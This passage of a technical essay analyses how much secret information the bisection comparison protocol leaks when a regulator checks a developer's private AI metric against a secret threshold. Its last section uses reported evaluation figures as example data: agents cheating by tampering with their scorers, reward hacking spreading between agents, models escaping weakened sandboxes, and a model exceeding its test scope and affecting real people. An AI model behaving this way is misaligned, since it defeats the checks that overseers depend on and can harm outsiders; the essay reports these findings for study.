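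3. The developer, which holds 0, now knows that the threshold is one of at most m + 1 values. The answer alone would have left it all 2^k values, so the ratio for the developer is at least 2^k ÷ (m + 1).

4. Multiplying the two ratios gives at least 2^k, so one of them must be at least 2^(k/2).

A protocol designer must expose either the threshold, by choosing a small m, or the metric, by choosing a large one. Bisection is at one extreme of this tradeoff. When both numbers are 0, the parties reveal every bit, and the developer learns that the threshold is exactly 0, though it would have learned nothing about the threshold from the answer alone. For 32-bit numbers, the answer alone leaves about 4.3 billion times as many possible thresholds as the full exchange does, which is the maximum ratio.

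The result also applies to some cases where two parties each hold part of a total. Feigenbaum and colleagues consider two taxpayers who want a bridge only if its combined value to them is at least its cost. Similarly, two companies that train a model together might want to know whether their combined compute reaches a limit, without telling each other how much they contributed. If their shares are x and y and the limit is c, then x + y is at least c exactly when x is at least c − y. The second company can therefore subtract its share from the limit, and the two can compare the result with the first company's share. Feigenbaum and colleagues show that this is the same as the millionaires' problem when the limit is at the top of each party's scale.

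### What the worst-case bound leaves out

The bound doesn't apply to the garbled circuits and oblivious transfers of the previous section. The PAR counts every input that is logically consistent with the messages, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could break the encryption, but the simulator guarantee covers only observers with bounded computing power.

Feigenbaum and colleagues note that one could adapt their ratio to cryptography by counting two inputs as indistinguishable when no efficient computation can tell them apart. They expected no new insight from this, which makes sense because every secure protocol would have a ratio of 1 for every pair.

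They had other reasons for avoiding cryptography. It relies on unproved assumptions and often requires a lot of communication or infrastructure. Their example was the protocol that routes traffic across the internet. Researchers had proposed many secure versions, but none came into use, partly because they required a worldwide system for managing keys. The assumptions are still unproved, but communication is a minor concern for a threshold check because a garbled comparison takes so little data.

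The bound does not apply to public thresholds either, but for a different reason. The developer can do the comparison alone and send only the answer, so the PAR is 1 whatever the metric is.

*On Communication Protocols that Compute Almost Privately* (Comi, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) generalizes this to problems in which the cells for each answer already form a rectangle. When such a problem has only two answers, the parties can always solve it with perfect privacy by asking each other whether their numbers lie in certain ranges. A check against a public limit is one such problem, because the rows above the limit form one rectangle and the rest form another. A comparison of two secrets is not, because the boundary between its two answers is a staircase.

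### The bisection protocol, step by step

In the bisection protocol, each bit a party reads out shows which half of the remaining range contains that party's number. The exchange stops at the first bit that differs, and the party whose number is in the upper half has the larger number.

Suppose a capability test gives scores from 0 to 63, which fit in six bits, and the regulator's secret threshold is 40, or 101000 in binary. A developer's score of 12 (001100) differs from the threshold at the first bit, so the regulator learns that the score is between 0 and 31. It would have learned from the answer alone that the score was between 0 and 40, so the messages rule out only nine more values.

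A score of 39 (100111) has the same first two bits as the threshold and differs at the third. The regulator learns that the score is between 32 and 39, so 8 candidates remain instead of 41. A score of 41 (101001) differs from the threshold only at the last bit, so the regulator learns it exactly. The table shows these cases and three more.

| Developer's score | First bit that differs | Range left by the answer | Range left by the protocol | Ratio |
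| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1st | 0–40 | 0–31 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2nd | 41–63 | 48–63 | 1.4 |
| 39 | 3rd | 0–40 | 32–39 | 5.1 |
| 45 | 4th | 41–63 | 44–47 | 5.8 |
| 41 | 6th | 41–63 | 41 | 23 |
| 40 | None | 0–40 | 40 | 41 |

The developer also learns something about the regulator's secret threshold. A developer with a score of 12 learns only that the threshold is 32 or higher. A developer with a score of 41, which fails by one point, learns that the threshold is exactly 40 and can aim for 40 next time. If the regulator kept the threshold secret to prevent gaming, it would lose that protection against this second developer.

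Scores close to the threshold usually leak the most, but not always. If the threshold were 32 (100000), a score of 31 (011111) would differ at the first bit. The regulator would learn that the score is between 0 and 31, but from the answer alone it would already know that the score is between 0 and 32. A developer can't tell beforehand how much a score near the threshold will leak, because that depends on the secret threshold.

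### The average for uniform numbers

If the two numbers are independent and every value is equally likely, each bit matches with probability 1/2, so the first j bits all match with probability 2^(−j). Half of all runs therefore stop after one round, in which each party sends one bit. A quarter stop after two rounds, and an eighth after three. The average is about two rounds, or four bits in total, however long the numbers are. About one run in a thousand gets past the tenth bit.

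For such uniform inputs, Feigenbaum and colleagues calculated that bisection has an average-case subjective PAR of exactly

k/2 + 1.

The average is 4 for the six-bit scale and 17 for 32-bit numbers. If both parties instead revealed their full numbers, it would be about 43 for the six-bit scale and 2.9 billion for 32-bit numbers.

A threshold of 40 helps explain the formula. The protocol can then end in seven ways, which divide the 64 scores into groups of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. A smaller group has a higher ratio but contains proportionally fewer scores, so the two effects cancel. The eight scores from 32 to 39 add 8/64 × 41/8 = 41/64 to the average, and the single score of 40 adds 1/64 × 41/1 = 41/64.

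Each group adds the share of the scale that its answer covers. With a threshold of 40, three groups have the answer "does not exceed" and add 41/64 each, while four have the answer "exceeds" and add 23/64 each, for a total of about 3.4. The total varies with the threshold and averages 4 over all 64 thresholds. Each additional bit creates one more way for the protocol to end, and its answer covers about half the scale, so the average PAR rises by 0.5.

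An average of 17 is low for numbers with 4.3 billion possible values, but few runs have a ratio close to it. Half of all runs have a ratio of 2 or less, and 15 in 16 have a ratio of 16 or less. Rare runs with very large ratios raise the average to 17. Only about one run in a million stops at the 20th bit, but its ratio is around 500,000, so these runs add as much to the average as all the runs that stop at the tenth bit. A developer therefore can't count on a leak of a known size. It will usually reveal little, but has a small chance of revealing nearly everything about its number.

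Feigenbaum and colleagues left open whether another plain protocol has a better average. Bisection's good average is also specific to comparison. Comi and colleagues found that bisection does badly, both on average and in the worst case, for testing whether two numbers are equal. The average of k/2 + 1 holds only for uniform inputs, so metrics with another distribution can give a different average.

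### The same leak in bits

Another way to measure leakage is in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. *New lower bounds for privacy in communication protocols* (Kerenidis, Laurière and Xiao, 2013) compares this kind of measure with the PAR. It counts how many bits someone who already knows the answer learns about the inputs from the transcript.

For bisection with long uniform numbers, the calculation is short. The regulator knows its own bits, so all it learns from the transcript is where the protocol stopped. An event with probability 2^(−j) carries j bits of information, and the protocol stops at bit j with exactly that probability. The average is

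1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2 bits.

These 2 bits include the answer, because a regulator that knows where the protocol stopped and what its own bit was there also knows who has the larger number. The transcript leakage is what remains after subtracting what the answer alone reveals.

That amount depends on the threshold. If a fraction p of all metrics would get the answer "does not exceed", the answer carries

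−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 bit when the threshold is in the middle of the scale and close to 0 when it is near either end, because the regulator could then have guessed the answer. The average over all values of p between 0 and 1 is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. The expected transcript leakage is therefore

2 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.28 bits.

By symmetry, the developer learns the same amount about the threshold. On the six-bit scale with a threshold of 40, the regulator learns about 1.03 bits, slightly less than this average.

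A leak of 1.28 bits means that the messages typically shrink the set of candidates by a factor of about 2.4. The PAR is much higher, at 17, because it averages the ratios themselves, while the measure in bits averages their logarithms. A run with a ratio of a million adds a million to the first sum but only 20 to the second. As the numbers get longer, the PAR keeps growing, but the leakage stays at 1.28 bits.

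Which average is more appropriate depends on what exposure would do to the developer. If each halving of the range does about the same harm, bits are the natural unit. But if the harm comes almost entirely from revealing a precise figure, as it may with training compute, then 1.28 bits is too reassuring. Such a developer would do better to ask directly how likely a precise leak is. For uniform 32-bit numbers, the chance that the regulator learns the metric to within a thousandth of the scale is about 1 in 500. (The first nine bits have to match, and the parties then reveal a tenth.)

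### Eavesdroppers and published transcripts

An eavesdropper learns much more by the PAR measure, even on average. For uniform numbers, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that no plain protocol for comparison has an average-case objective PAR below about 2^k. Bisection has an average of

3 × 2^(k−1) − 1/2,

which is 95.5 on the six-bit scale and about 6.4 billion for 32-bit numbers.

The lower bound comes from counting transcripts. Suppose a score of 3 with a threshold of 3 gave the same transcript as a score of 5 with a threshold of 5. The inputs that produce a given transcript form a rectangle, so a score of 5 with a threshold of 3 would give that transcript too. But the answer for that pair is "exceeds", and for the equal pairs it is "does not exceed". Each of the 2^k equal pairs therefore needs its own transcript. So does each of the 2^k − 1 pairs in which the score is one above the threshold.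 As in the subjective case, each transcript adds the share of the table that its answer covers, which is about half, so these roughly 2 × 2^k transcripts add up to about 2^k.

Kerenidis and colleagues later showed that an outsider's PAR is at least 2^k − 1 for any distribution of the inputs, if region sizes are weighted by probability.

Measured in bits, however, the eavesdropper's average gain is small, and Kerenidis and colleagues show that it stays below a constant for uniform inputs. In a typical run the parties send four random bits, one of which amounts to the answer, so the eavesdropper learns roughly 3 bits about the two numbers together beyond the answer. As with the subjective PAR, the huge ratio comes from rare runs in which the numbers are close. Those runs raise the ratio even more here, because an eavesdropper who sees a long exchange narrows down both numbers at once.

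The regulator and the developer should encrypt the channel whichever leakage measure they prefer. An eavesdropper learns the same range for the developer's metric as the regulator does. With a score of 39 and a threshold of 40, that range is 32 to 39. The developer may not mind if the regulator knows this, but it is hiding the score mainly from competitors. The eavesdropper also learns that the threshold is between 40 and 47, which every other developer subject to it would like to know.

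For the same reasons, neither party can publish the transcript to show that the check was done properly. They can publish the answer, but outsiders then have to take their word for it.

Encrypting the channel is easy, but it weakens the case for a protocol without cryptography. An ordinary secure internet connection typically sends a few kilobytes to get started, at least as much as an entire garbled comparison. The two officials on the phone would need a secure line.

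### A weaker promise that covers every case

Average-case privacy guarantees nothing about any particular pair of numbers. In *Cryptography with Weak Privacy*, Beimel, Ishai and colleagues (2025) study a guarantee that covers every pair but is much weaker. An observer may learn a lot about a secret but can't completely rule out any possible value.

Their definition of weak privacy has a parameter p between 0 and 1. For anything the observer might see and any two values of the secret, the probability of seeing it with one value must be at least p times the probability of seeing it with the other. When p is 1, every value produces the same messages with the same probability, which is perfect privacy. Any p above 0 ensures that nothing the observer sees can rule out a value. The condition doesn't depend on how likely the values are to begin with, so nobody has to know the distribution of the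 inputs.

For a comparison, the answer itself rules out some values, so the promise can only cover the values that give the same answer. Bisection breaks this promise in nearly every run. For example, with a threshold of 40 and a score of 12, the messages rule out every score from 32 to 40, although those scores would give the same answer.

The strength of the promise depends on p. Suppose an answer leaves six possible failure rates, from 0% to 5%, and the regulator considers them equally likely. If p is 0.01, the messages could be 100 times as likely under a rate of 4% as under each of the others. The regulator would then be about 95% sure that the rate is 4%, up from 17%. The developer's failure rate would hardly be private, even though the regulator couldn't rule out any of the six.

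Beimel and colleagues acknowledge that the notion may seem unrealistically weak, but they show that it can help build schemes with conventional security. One example is secret sharing, in which several people each hold a piece of a secret and only certain groups can reconstruct it. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they turn a weakly private secret-sharing scheme into one that is secure against observers with bounded computing power and, for some kinds of groups, has much smaller pieces.

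Two parties who exchange only plain messages can't achieve even weak privacy for a comparison, at least if the answer must always be right. Suppose the developer's metric is 0 and the regulator's threshold is at the top of the scale. Every metric would give this regulator the same answer, so weak privacy requires that the developer's messages be possible for every metric. Likewise, the regulator's messages must be possible for every threshold, since every threshold would give this developer the same answer. But then any pair of numbers could have produced the exchange, including pairs with the opposite answer, so the parties couldn't have worked out the answer from it.

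Choosing messages at random doesn't help, because the argument depends only on which messages are possible, not on how likely they are. The parties need something more than plain messages. Beimel and colleagues also give weakly private protocols that use oblivious transfer, but two parties with no outside help normally need cryptography to get it.

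## What it means to know the input distribution

The averages for bisection are based on the assumption that every value is equally likely. To rely on such an average, a regulator has to replace that assumption with something it knows about real metrics, and it isn't obvious what the regulator would need to know.

### Frequencies, beliefs and assumptions

People use "the distribution" to mean at least three things. The true frequencies are how often developers' metrics take each value, and they determine how often a run continues for many bits. The regulator's beliefs are how likely it considers each value of a particular metric before the check, and they determine how much it learns from the messages. The designer's assumption is the distribution the designer used to calculate average leakage when choosing the protocol.

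Feigenbaum and colleagues use all three. In their auction example, the distribution consists of market statistics that the auctioneer knows. Their theorems assume the numbers are drawn uniformly at random. When they discuss other distributions, they refer to the protocol designer's beliefs.

The three can differ a lot. For the capability test with scores from 0 to 63 and a secret threshold of 40, the designer might assume that all 64 scores are equally likely. Current models could instead all score between 36 and 43, with these eight scores equally common. The regulator may or may not know this.

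| True scores | Regulator's beliefs | Average transcript leakage | Chance that the regulator learns the exact score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–63 (as the designer assumed) | 0–63 | 1.03 bits | 3% |
| 36–43 | 36–43 | 0.80 bits | 25% |
| 36–43 | 0–63 | 3.3 bits | 25% |

With this threshold, bisection reveals a score exactly if it is 40 or 41. These are 2 of the 64 scores in the designer's calculation, but only 8 scores occur, so exact exposure is eight times as common as the designer expected. The leakage in bits also depends on what the regulator already believed about the score. If it knew that the score was between 36 and 43, it learns little from the messages. If it thought that any score was possible, it learns more than three times as much as the designer calculated.

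### Weighing candidates by probability

The original PAR counts candidates, which can be misleading because a large set of candidates may contain only one that is at all likely. Suppose the regulator already knows that the score is either 12 or 39. If it is 12, bisection leaves 32 of the 41 candidates, so the ratio is only 1.3. But bisection has ruled out 39, so the regulator now knows the score.

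Ada, Chattopadhyay and colleagues corrected this in *The Hardness of Being Private* (2012) by measuring each set by its total probability instead of its size. In the example, the answer "does not exceed" leaves a set with probability 1, and the messages leave a set with probability 1/2, so the ratio is 2.

The correction also makes the average easy to calculate. Fix the regulator's threshold, and consider a transcript that occurs with probability q and leads to an answer that occurs with probability p. Its ratio is p/q. Since it occurs with probability q, it adds q × p/q = p to the average. The average PAR for that threshold is therefore the sum, over the two answers, of

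(probability of the answer) × (number of transcripts that can lead to it).

Once the threshold is fixed, bisection on k-bit numbers can end in only k + 1 ways, because it either stops at one of the k bits or finds that all of them match. Each of the two answers therefore has at most k + 1 transcripts, so the average over the answers is also at most k + 1. The same argument applies to what the developer learns about the threshold. Bisection therefore has an average subjective PAR of at most k + 1 under any distribution, even one in which the metric depends on the threshold. For 32-bit numbers the bound is 33, compared with 17 for uniform inputs. Ada and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

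Feigenbaum and colleagues had conjectured that, for every distribution, some protocol would have an average PAR that grows only in proportion to k. Their PAR counts candidates rather than weighting them by probability, and bisection can do very badly by that measure. If both numbers are certain to be 0, bisection has a PAR of 2^k even though there is nothing to learn. The probability-weighted PAR in that case is 1.

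They had also considered weighting by probability and found it problematic. In their counterexample, a party reveals only whether its number is 0. Suppose that number is a failure rate from 0% to 100% and the answer to the check rules nothing out.

- If the rate is 0 in 99 cases out of 100, the message nearly always gives away the exact rate. The counting PAR averages about 100.
- If the rate is 0 in only 1 case out of 100, the message nearly always leaves 100 candidates. The counting PAR averages about 2.

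The probability-weighted PAR is 2 in both cases, because two transcripts lead to a single answer. Feigenbaum and colleagues think any reasonable measure should rate the privacy as bad in one case and good in the other. But a regulator that knows the frequencies would already guess 0 in the first case and be right 99% of the time. It learns only about 0.08 bits from the message in either case. Their objection matters when the regulator's beliefs differ from the true frequencies, because the message can then surprise it.

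### Five bits can be everything

Klauck's *On quantum and approximate privacy* also measures transcript leakage in bits, but takes the largest value over all input distributions, so nobody has to know the real one.

Ada and colleagues linked this measure to their PAR. The average of a set of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the expected leakage to each party is at most the logarithm of that party's PAR. For bisection, this gives at most

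log₂(k + 1) bits,

or about 5 bits for 32-bit numbers. Some distributions reach this limit. If the threshold is at the top of the scale, the answer is always "does not exceed", and all 33 ways for the run to end remain possible. If they are also equally likely, the regulator learns exactly log₂ 33 bits.

The 5-bit limit holds without any knowledge of the distribution. Five bits is a small share of 32, but the metric may have fewer than 32 bits of uncertainty to begin with, in which case the limit gives less average-case privacy than that share suggests.

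Suppose the threshold is 0, and an 8-bit metric is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. The answer is always "exceeds", so the regulator learns nothing from it. But every bit of the threshold is 0, so bisection stops at the first 1 in the metric, and each of the eight values has its first 1 in a different position. The regulator therefore always learns the exact metric. The leakage is 3 bits, which is all the information in a choice among eight equally likely values, and is slightly below the limit of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17.

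A developer therefore has to judge a leak by comparing it with what the regulator didn't know beforehand, rather than with the length of the number. This again requires estimating the regulator's beliefs.

### Putting a known distribution to use

If both sides know the distribution, they can use it to reduce the leakage. Before the run, each side uses a public table to replace its number with a quantile, the share of metrics at or below that value. They then run bisection on the quantiles. A larger value never has a smaller quantile, so the order stays the same, but the metric is now spread evenly over the scale. *Probabilistic solution of Yao's millionaires' problem* (Bessonov, Grigoriev and Shpilrain, 2017) recommends this step, known in statistics as the inverse transform method, for numbers that aren't uniformly distributed.

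For example, suppose half of all models have a failure rate of 1% or less, a developer's rate is 4%, and the regulator's threshold is 1%. On an ordinary 7-bit scale, each party first says whether its number is at least 64%, then 32%, 16% and 8%, and both say no each time. Their answers first differ at 4%, so the regulator learns that the rate is between 4% and 7%. On the quantile scale, the first question is whether the number is above 1%. The developer says yes and the regulator says no, so the comparison ends there and the regulator learns only that the rate is above the threshold.

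The method needs an adjustment when a few values have much of the probability. Suppose 30% of models have a failure rate of exactly 0. They fill the bottom 30% of the quantile scale, so if they all got the same label, the labels would be far from uniform. A developer with a rate of 0 can instead pick a random label from that range. The regulator always uses the highest label in its threshold's range, so a metric equal to the threshold never gets a higher label than the threshold, and the answer is still correct.

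A random label doesn't hide a common value for long, though. If the threshold is 1%, the regulator can already learn from the second question that the developer's label is in the bottom quarter of the scale, which means the rate is 0. The result of the check alone would have left both 0% and 1% possible.

When relabelling works, the gain is considerable. If the metric is uniform on the new scale and independent of the threshold, runs are as short as they are for uniform numbers, whatever the threshold is. The regulator then learns less than 2 bits on average, including the answer, compared with a limit of about 5 bits for 32-bit numbers with an unknown distribution. In the example with the eight powers of two, relabelling reduces the leakage from 3 bits to 1.75. (A regulator that knew this distribution would have no reason to run the check, since it would already know the answer.)

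Both conditions are necessary. Two rival companies' scores might each be uniform on the quantile scale over the years but always stay within a point of each other. Most of their comparisons would then run to nearly the last bit. Independence also fails if a regulator sets its threshold after looking at the developer's earlier results, or if a developer knows roughly where the threshold is and aims just below it.

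Relabelling by the metric's quantiles doesn't necessarily protect the threshold. Bessonov and colleagues assume that the two numbers being compared have the same distribution, so both are uniform after relabelling. That might be reasonable for two millionaires comparing their wealth, but a regulator that wants to inspect only the worst few models will set its threshold near the top of the scale. If developers know this, the threshold is not uniform from their point of view.

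The table is also hard to make in practice. To publish the quantiles of a private metric, someone first has to collect the metric from many developers, which is the kind of disclosure a threshold check is meant to avoid.

Klauck's paper also proves a limit on what such tailoring can achieve. Suppose that for every distribution, a tailored protocol could achieve a given small error rate and leakage. Then a single protocol in which the parties share random coin flips has at most twice that error and twice that leakage on every distribution. Knowing the hardest distribution in advance can therefore reduce its leakage by about half at best. Larger gains are possible only for easier distributions.

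### When the table is wrong

The answer stays correct despite errors in the table, as long as both sides use the same table and it gives different values different labels in the right order. Errors only affect how much information leaks, and there is a simple limit on how much.

Suppose that for every possible threshold, the true density of the metric is nowhere more than c times the assumed density. The labels that share their first j bits with the threshold make up a fraction 1/2^j of the scale, so a metric falls among them with a probability of at most

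c / 2^j.

This is the chance that the first j bits all match, so that a run reveals at least j bits. If the table is exactly right, c is 1, and the first ten bits match in about 0.1% of runs. If c is 8, that can rise to 0.8%, and the average run can take up to five rounds instead of two. In the capability test at the start of this section, the true scores were eight times as dense between 36 and 43 as the designer had assumed, and the chance of exact exposure also rose eightfold.

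A moderate error is therefore tolerable, but the limit is useful only if someone can vouch for the value of c, and past metrics offer little evidence about it. If the table is right, about 1 metric in 1,000 should have a label that matches a given threshold in the first ten bits, so a regulator looking at 50 past models would expect to find none. Even if c were 8, the regulator would still find none about two times in three. If a developer's metrics always fall within a thousandth of the scale from the threshold, c is at least 500 and the limit guarantees almost nothing.

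Kerenidis and colleagues studied how a slightly wrong distribution affects the two measures of leakage. In their example, each party holds either an ordinary number or a special value. A special value on either side determines the answer, but if both numbers are ordinary, the parties have to find out whether they are equal, which reveals a lot to an eavesdropper. With 32-bit numbers, the eavesdropper's probability-weighted PAR is at most 4 if both parties hold ordinary numbers once in 4.3 billion runs. If the true probability is higher by 1 in 65,536, a difference too small for any regulator to detect when estimating the distribution, the PAR is at least 65,537.

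The same error changes the leakage in bits by at most about a hundredth of a bit. Kerenidis and colleagues therefore consider the measure in bits more robust, and call the PAR "risk-averse" because it gives so much weight to rare, severe leaks. However, their general limit for the measure in bits is only useful for tiny errors. If the assumed distribution is off by 10%, the limit allows a change of about 29 bits for 32-bit numbers, so the limit of about 5 bits for bisection is far more informative. The bisection limit also means that a two-party comparison by bisection can't go wrong as badly as in the example, at least for the regulator and the developer.

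If nobody knows the distribution, one can assume it is uniform, but the choice of scale then determines the distribution. Grigoriev, Kish and Shpilrain assume a uniform distribution in *Yao’s Millionaires’ Problem and Public-Key Encryption Without Computational Assumptions* when they calculate how likely one party is to guess the other's number. Suppose all that anyone knows about a model is that its developer used between 10²³ and 10²⁷ operations to train it. The model has a 90% chance of exceeding 10²⁶ operations if the number of operations is uniformly distributed, but only a 25% chance if the exponent is.

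Grigoriev and colleagues recommend bisection for uniform numbers, but suggest a different protocol when the two numbers are likely to be close. For example, the regulator cuts a scale of a million values into about 1,000 intervals of about 1,000 values each, placing the cuts so that its threshold is at the end of an interval. It sends the developer the list of cuts, and the developer replies with the interval that contains its metric. That whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, so the regulator learns which side the metric is on.

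This protocol never narrows the metric to fewer than about 1,000 values, even when the two numbers are next to each other. By the counting measure, its worst ratio is about 1,000, roughly the lowest any plain protocol can achieve on a scale of this size. But it always lets the regulator narrow the metric to a thousandth of the scale or less, whereas half of all bisection runs with uniform numbers stop after the first bit. Grigoriev and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and also write that the chance of guessing a number correctly is essentially at most 1 in 1,000, independent of any assumptions. That is true only if no value in the interval is much more likely than the others, which is an assumption about the distribution.

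### Accepting some wrong answers

Bessonov and colleagues avoid exact messages. Each party starts at its own number and takes a random walk, moving up or down by one unit at each step with equal probability. The parties then compare the end points of their walks instead of their original numbers. On a scale from 1 to 1,000, each walk has 10,000 steps and typically ends about 100 units from its start.

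Only one party has to publish its end point. A developer could publish the end of its walk, which is in effect its metric with random noise added. The regulator could then compare that in private with its own end point or, for slightly more accuracy, with the threshold itself. The developer would learn nothing about the threshold from the exchange.

In simulations with uniform numbers from 1 to 1,000, the conclusion was correct about 90% of the time. Errors were more common when the numbers were close. When both parties walked, the answer was wrong in less than 2% of runs if the numbers differed by 300, but in about 47% if they differed by 10, which is barely better than a coin toss.

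Dividing the scale more finely makes the answers more accurate, but it also makes the walks shorter relative to the scale. Bessonov and colleagues use n^(4/3) steps for a scale of n values, and proved that with a billion values the answer is correct at least 99.1% of the time. A walk on that scale typically ends about a million units from its start, so the published end point reveals the number to within roughly a thousandth of the scale. They measure privacy by the chance of guessing the exact number, which here is less than one in a million. The protocol does very well by that measure, but the first three digits would probably be enough for a competitor.

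They also acknowledge that the assumption of uniform numbers "may be questionable" for the millionaires' problem. They mainly have encryption schemes in mind, where the parties can make the assumption hold by choosing their numbers at random. A developer's failure rate, by contrast, comes from an evaluation, and the developer may have worked to get it below a limit. If metrics cluster near the threshold, bisection leaks more than its designer expected but still gives the right answer, while the random walks give the wrong answer nearly half the time.

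## Why real evaluation results are not random inputs

Published safety scores give an idea of what private metrics look like. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, publicly records how AI models behave on the company's tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan publishes these rates for 20 models, and they can stand in for failure rates that a developer keeps private.

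### Five cheating rates and a secret limit

Suppose a regulator's secret threshold is 5.0%, matching the 1-in-20 limit xAI once set for restricted queries. Rates from 0% to 100%, measured in tenths of a percent, fit in 10 bits, and the threshold becomes 50, or 0000110010 in binary. The table shows how the bisection protocol would handle five of the published rates, including the lowest and the highest. Some come from the news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

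| Model | Cheating rate | Rounds | Range left by the answer | Range left by bisection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 5 | 0–5.0% | 0–3.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 6 | 0–5.0% | 3.2–4.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4 | 5.1–100% | 6.4–12.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 2 | 5.1–100% | 25.6–51.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1 | 5.1–100% | 51.2–100% |

The five rates take 3.6 rounds on average, compared with about 2 for uniform inputs. The threshold is near the bottom of the scale, so it starts with four zeros, as does every rate below 6.4%.

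Longer runs don't necessarily leak more, though. A regulator that hears "does not exceed" already knows that the rate is at most 5.0%, so it learns nothing more from the first four rounds. If it initially considered every rate equally likely, it learns an average of 1.8 bits beyond the answer from these five runs. For uniform inputs and the same threshold, the average is 1.7 bits.

However, the leak varies widely between models. The messages cut the number of candidates by a factor of 15 for Gemini 4 Neon, but only 1.6 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator that had seen the five rates, but didn't know which one belonged to the model it was checking, could always tell from the messages, because each rate falls in a different range.

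The rates are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The threshold lies inside this interval, so a repeat of the test could easily produce the opposite answer. This noise makes the metric partly random, but not uniform. If repeated tests were equally likely to give any rate in the interval, the comparison would take 5.7 rounds on average, because the whole interval is close to the threshold.

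### Scores crowd together

None of Gray Swan's 20 models cheated in more than 62.8% of runs, and six cheated in 4.1% or less. If cheating rates were uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%, we would expect about seven models above 62.8% and fewer than one at or below 4.1%.

Scores are even closer together in Gray Swan's Arena, a series of public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 challenge, which ranked 24 models, the success rate of attempts ranged from 0.3% against the hardest model to 11.4% against the easiest. On the 10-bit scale, all 24 rates have the same first three bits as any threshold below 12.8%, so comparing a rate with such a threshold takes at least four rounds.

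How closely the scores cluster depends partly on how the tester defines the rate. If the rate were the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds, it would range from about 4% for the most resistant model to about 84% for the least resistant. The same 24 models would then be spread over most of the scale.

Whether a model passes Anthropic's Siren test can also depend on how failure is defined. The test gives a model a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. The testers deliberately weaken the sandbox and leave something outside it that would help with the task. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models still often leave the sandbox, but misbehave much less than their predecessors once they are out. According to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude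 Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios and misuse what they find in 0.6% to 1.6%. With a limit of 5.0%, these models would fail if failure meant reaching outside the sandbox, but pass if it meant misusing what they found there.

Even with a fixed definition, a model's cheating rate can depend on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A table of past cheating rates would be useful for a threshold check only if the developers had all tested their agents under similar conditions.

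Scores can also cluster at the top of a scale. Kouremetis (2026) notes in *Every Model Cheats* that Anthropic described Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, as "saturated" because its model Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of them.

### Short tests allow few scores

Some tests are so slow or expensive that testers run them only a few dozen times. In one cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

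A test with 43 runs has only 44 possible results. One bad run gives a rate of 2.3%, two give 4.7% and three give 7.0%. If a model had two bad runs and the threshold were 5.0%, bisection would reveal that its rate was between 3.2% and 4.7%. That range contains 16 values on the 10-bit scale, but the only possible result within it is two bad runs, so a regulator that knew the number of runs would learn the exact result.

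Tests with even fewer runs are common. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether three OpenAI models could break into a practice corporate network with no planted weakness. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

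Such a test has 13 possible scores, and these three models scored at or near the two ends. Suppose the regulator's secret threshold is 9, or 1001 in binary. A score of 12 is 1100, so the two numbers first differ at the second bit. From this, the regulator learns that the score is at least 12. Since 12 is the maximum, the regulator now knows the exact score.

Studies with human participants can be just as small. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed a biology task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Encoding such a result in 32 bits would make the number longer but wouldn't add any candidate values.

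### Limits follow models, and developers follow limits

Short runs also require the threshold to be independent of the metric, which real thresholds usually aren't. A threshold far above or below every current model wouldn't distinguish between them, so regulators and developers tend to set thresholds near the values of models they know. EU and Californian law both provide for updating thresholds as the technology advances.

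Current models are also close to their developers' own capability thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had passed CB-1, its first threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its second. When Mythos 5.2 also stayed below CB-2, Mowshowitz asked Anthropic how high a score would have triggered it. If a company sets the threshold only after seeing the score, the two can't be independent.

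Dependence between metrics and thresholds lengthens runs even when each is uniform across the scale. Suppose a regulator secretly sets each developer's limit at the failure rate of its previous model, and each new model's rate is equally likely to fall anywhere up to a hundredth of the scale above or below the old one. A comparison then takes about seven rounds on average, and about two times in three it narrows the new rate to a range no wider than 1/128 of the scale. A regulator that knows how little these rates change could have guessed much of this, so the leak is smaller than seven rounds would suggest, but the developer's rate is still confined to a narrow range.

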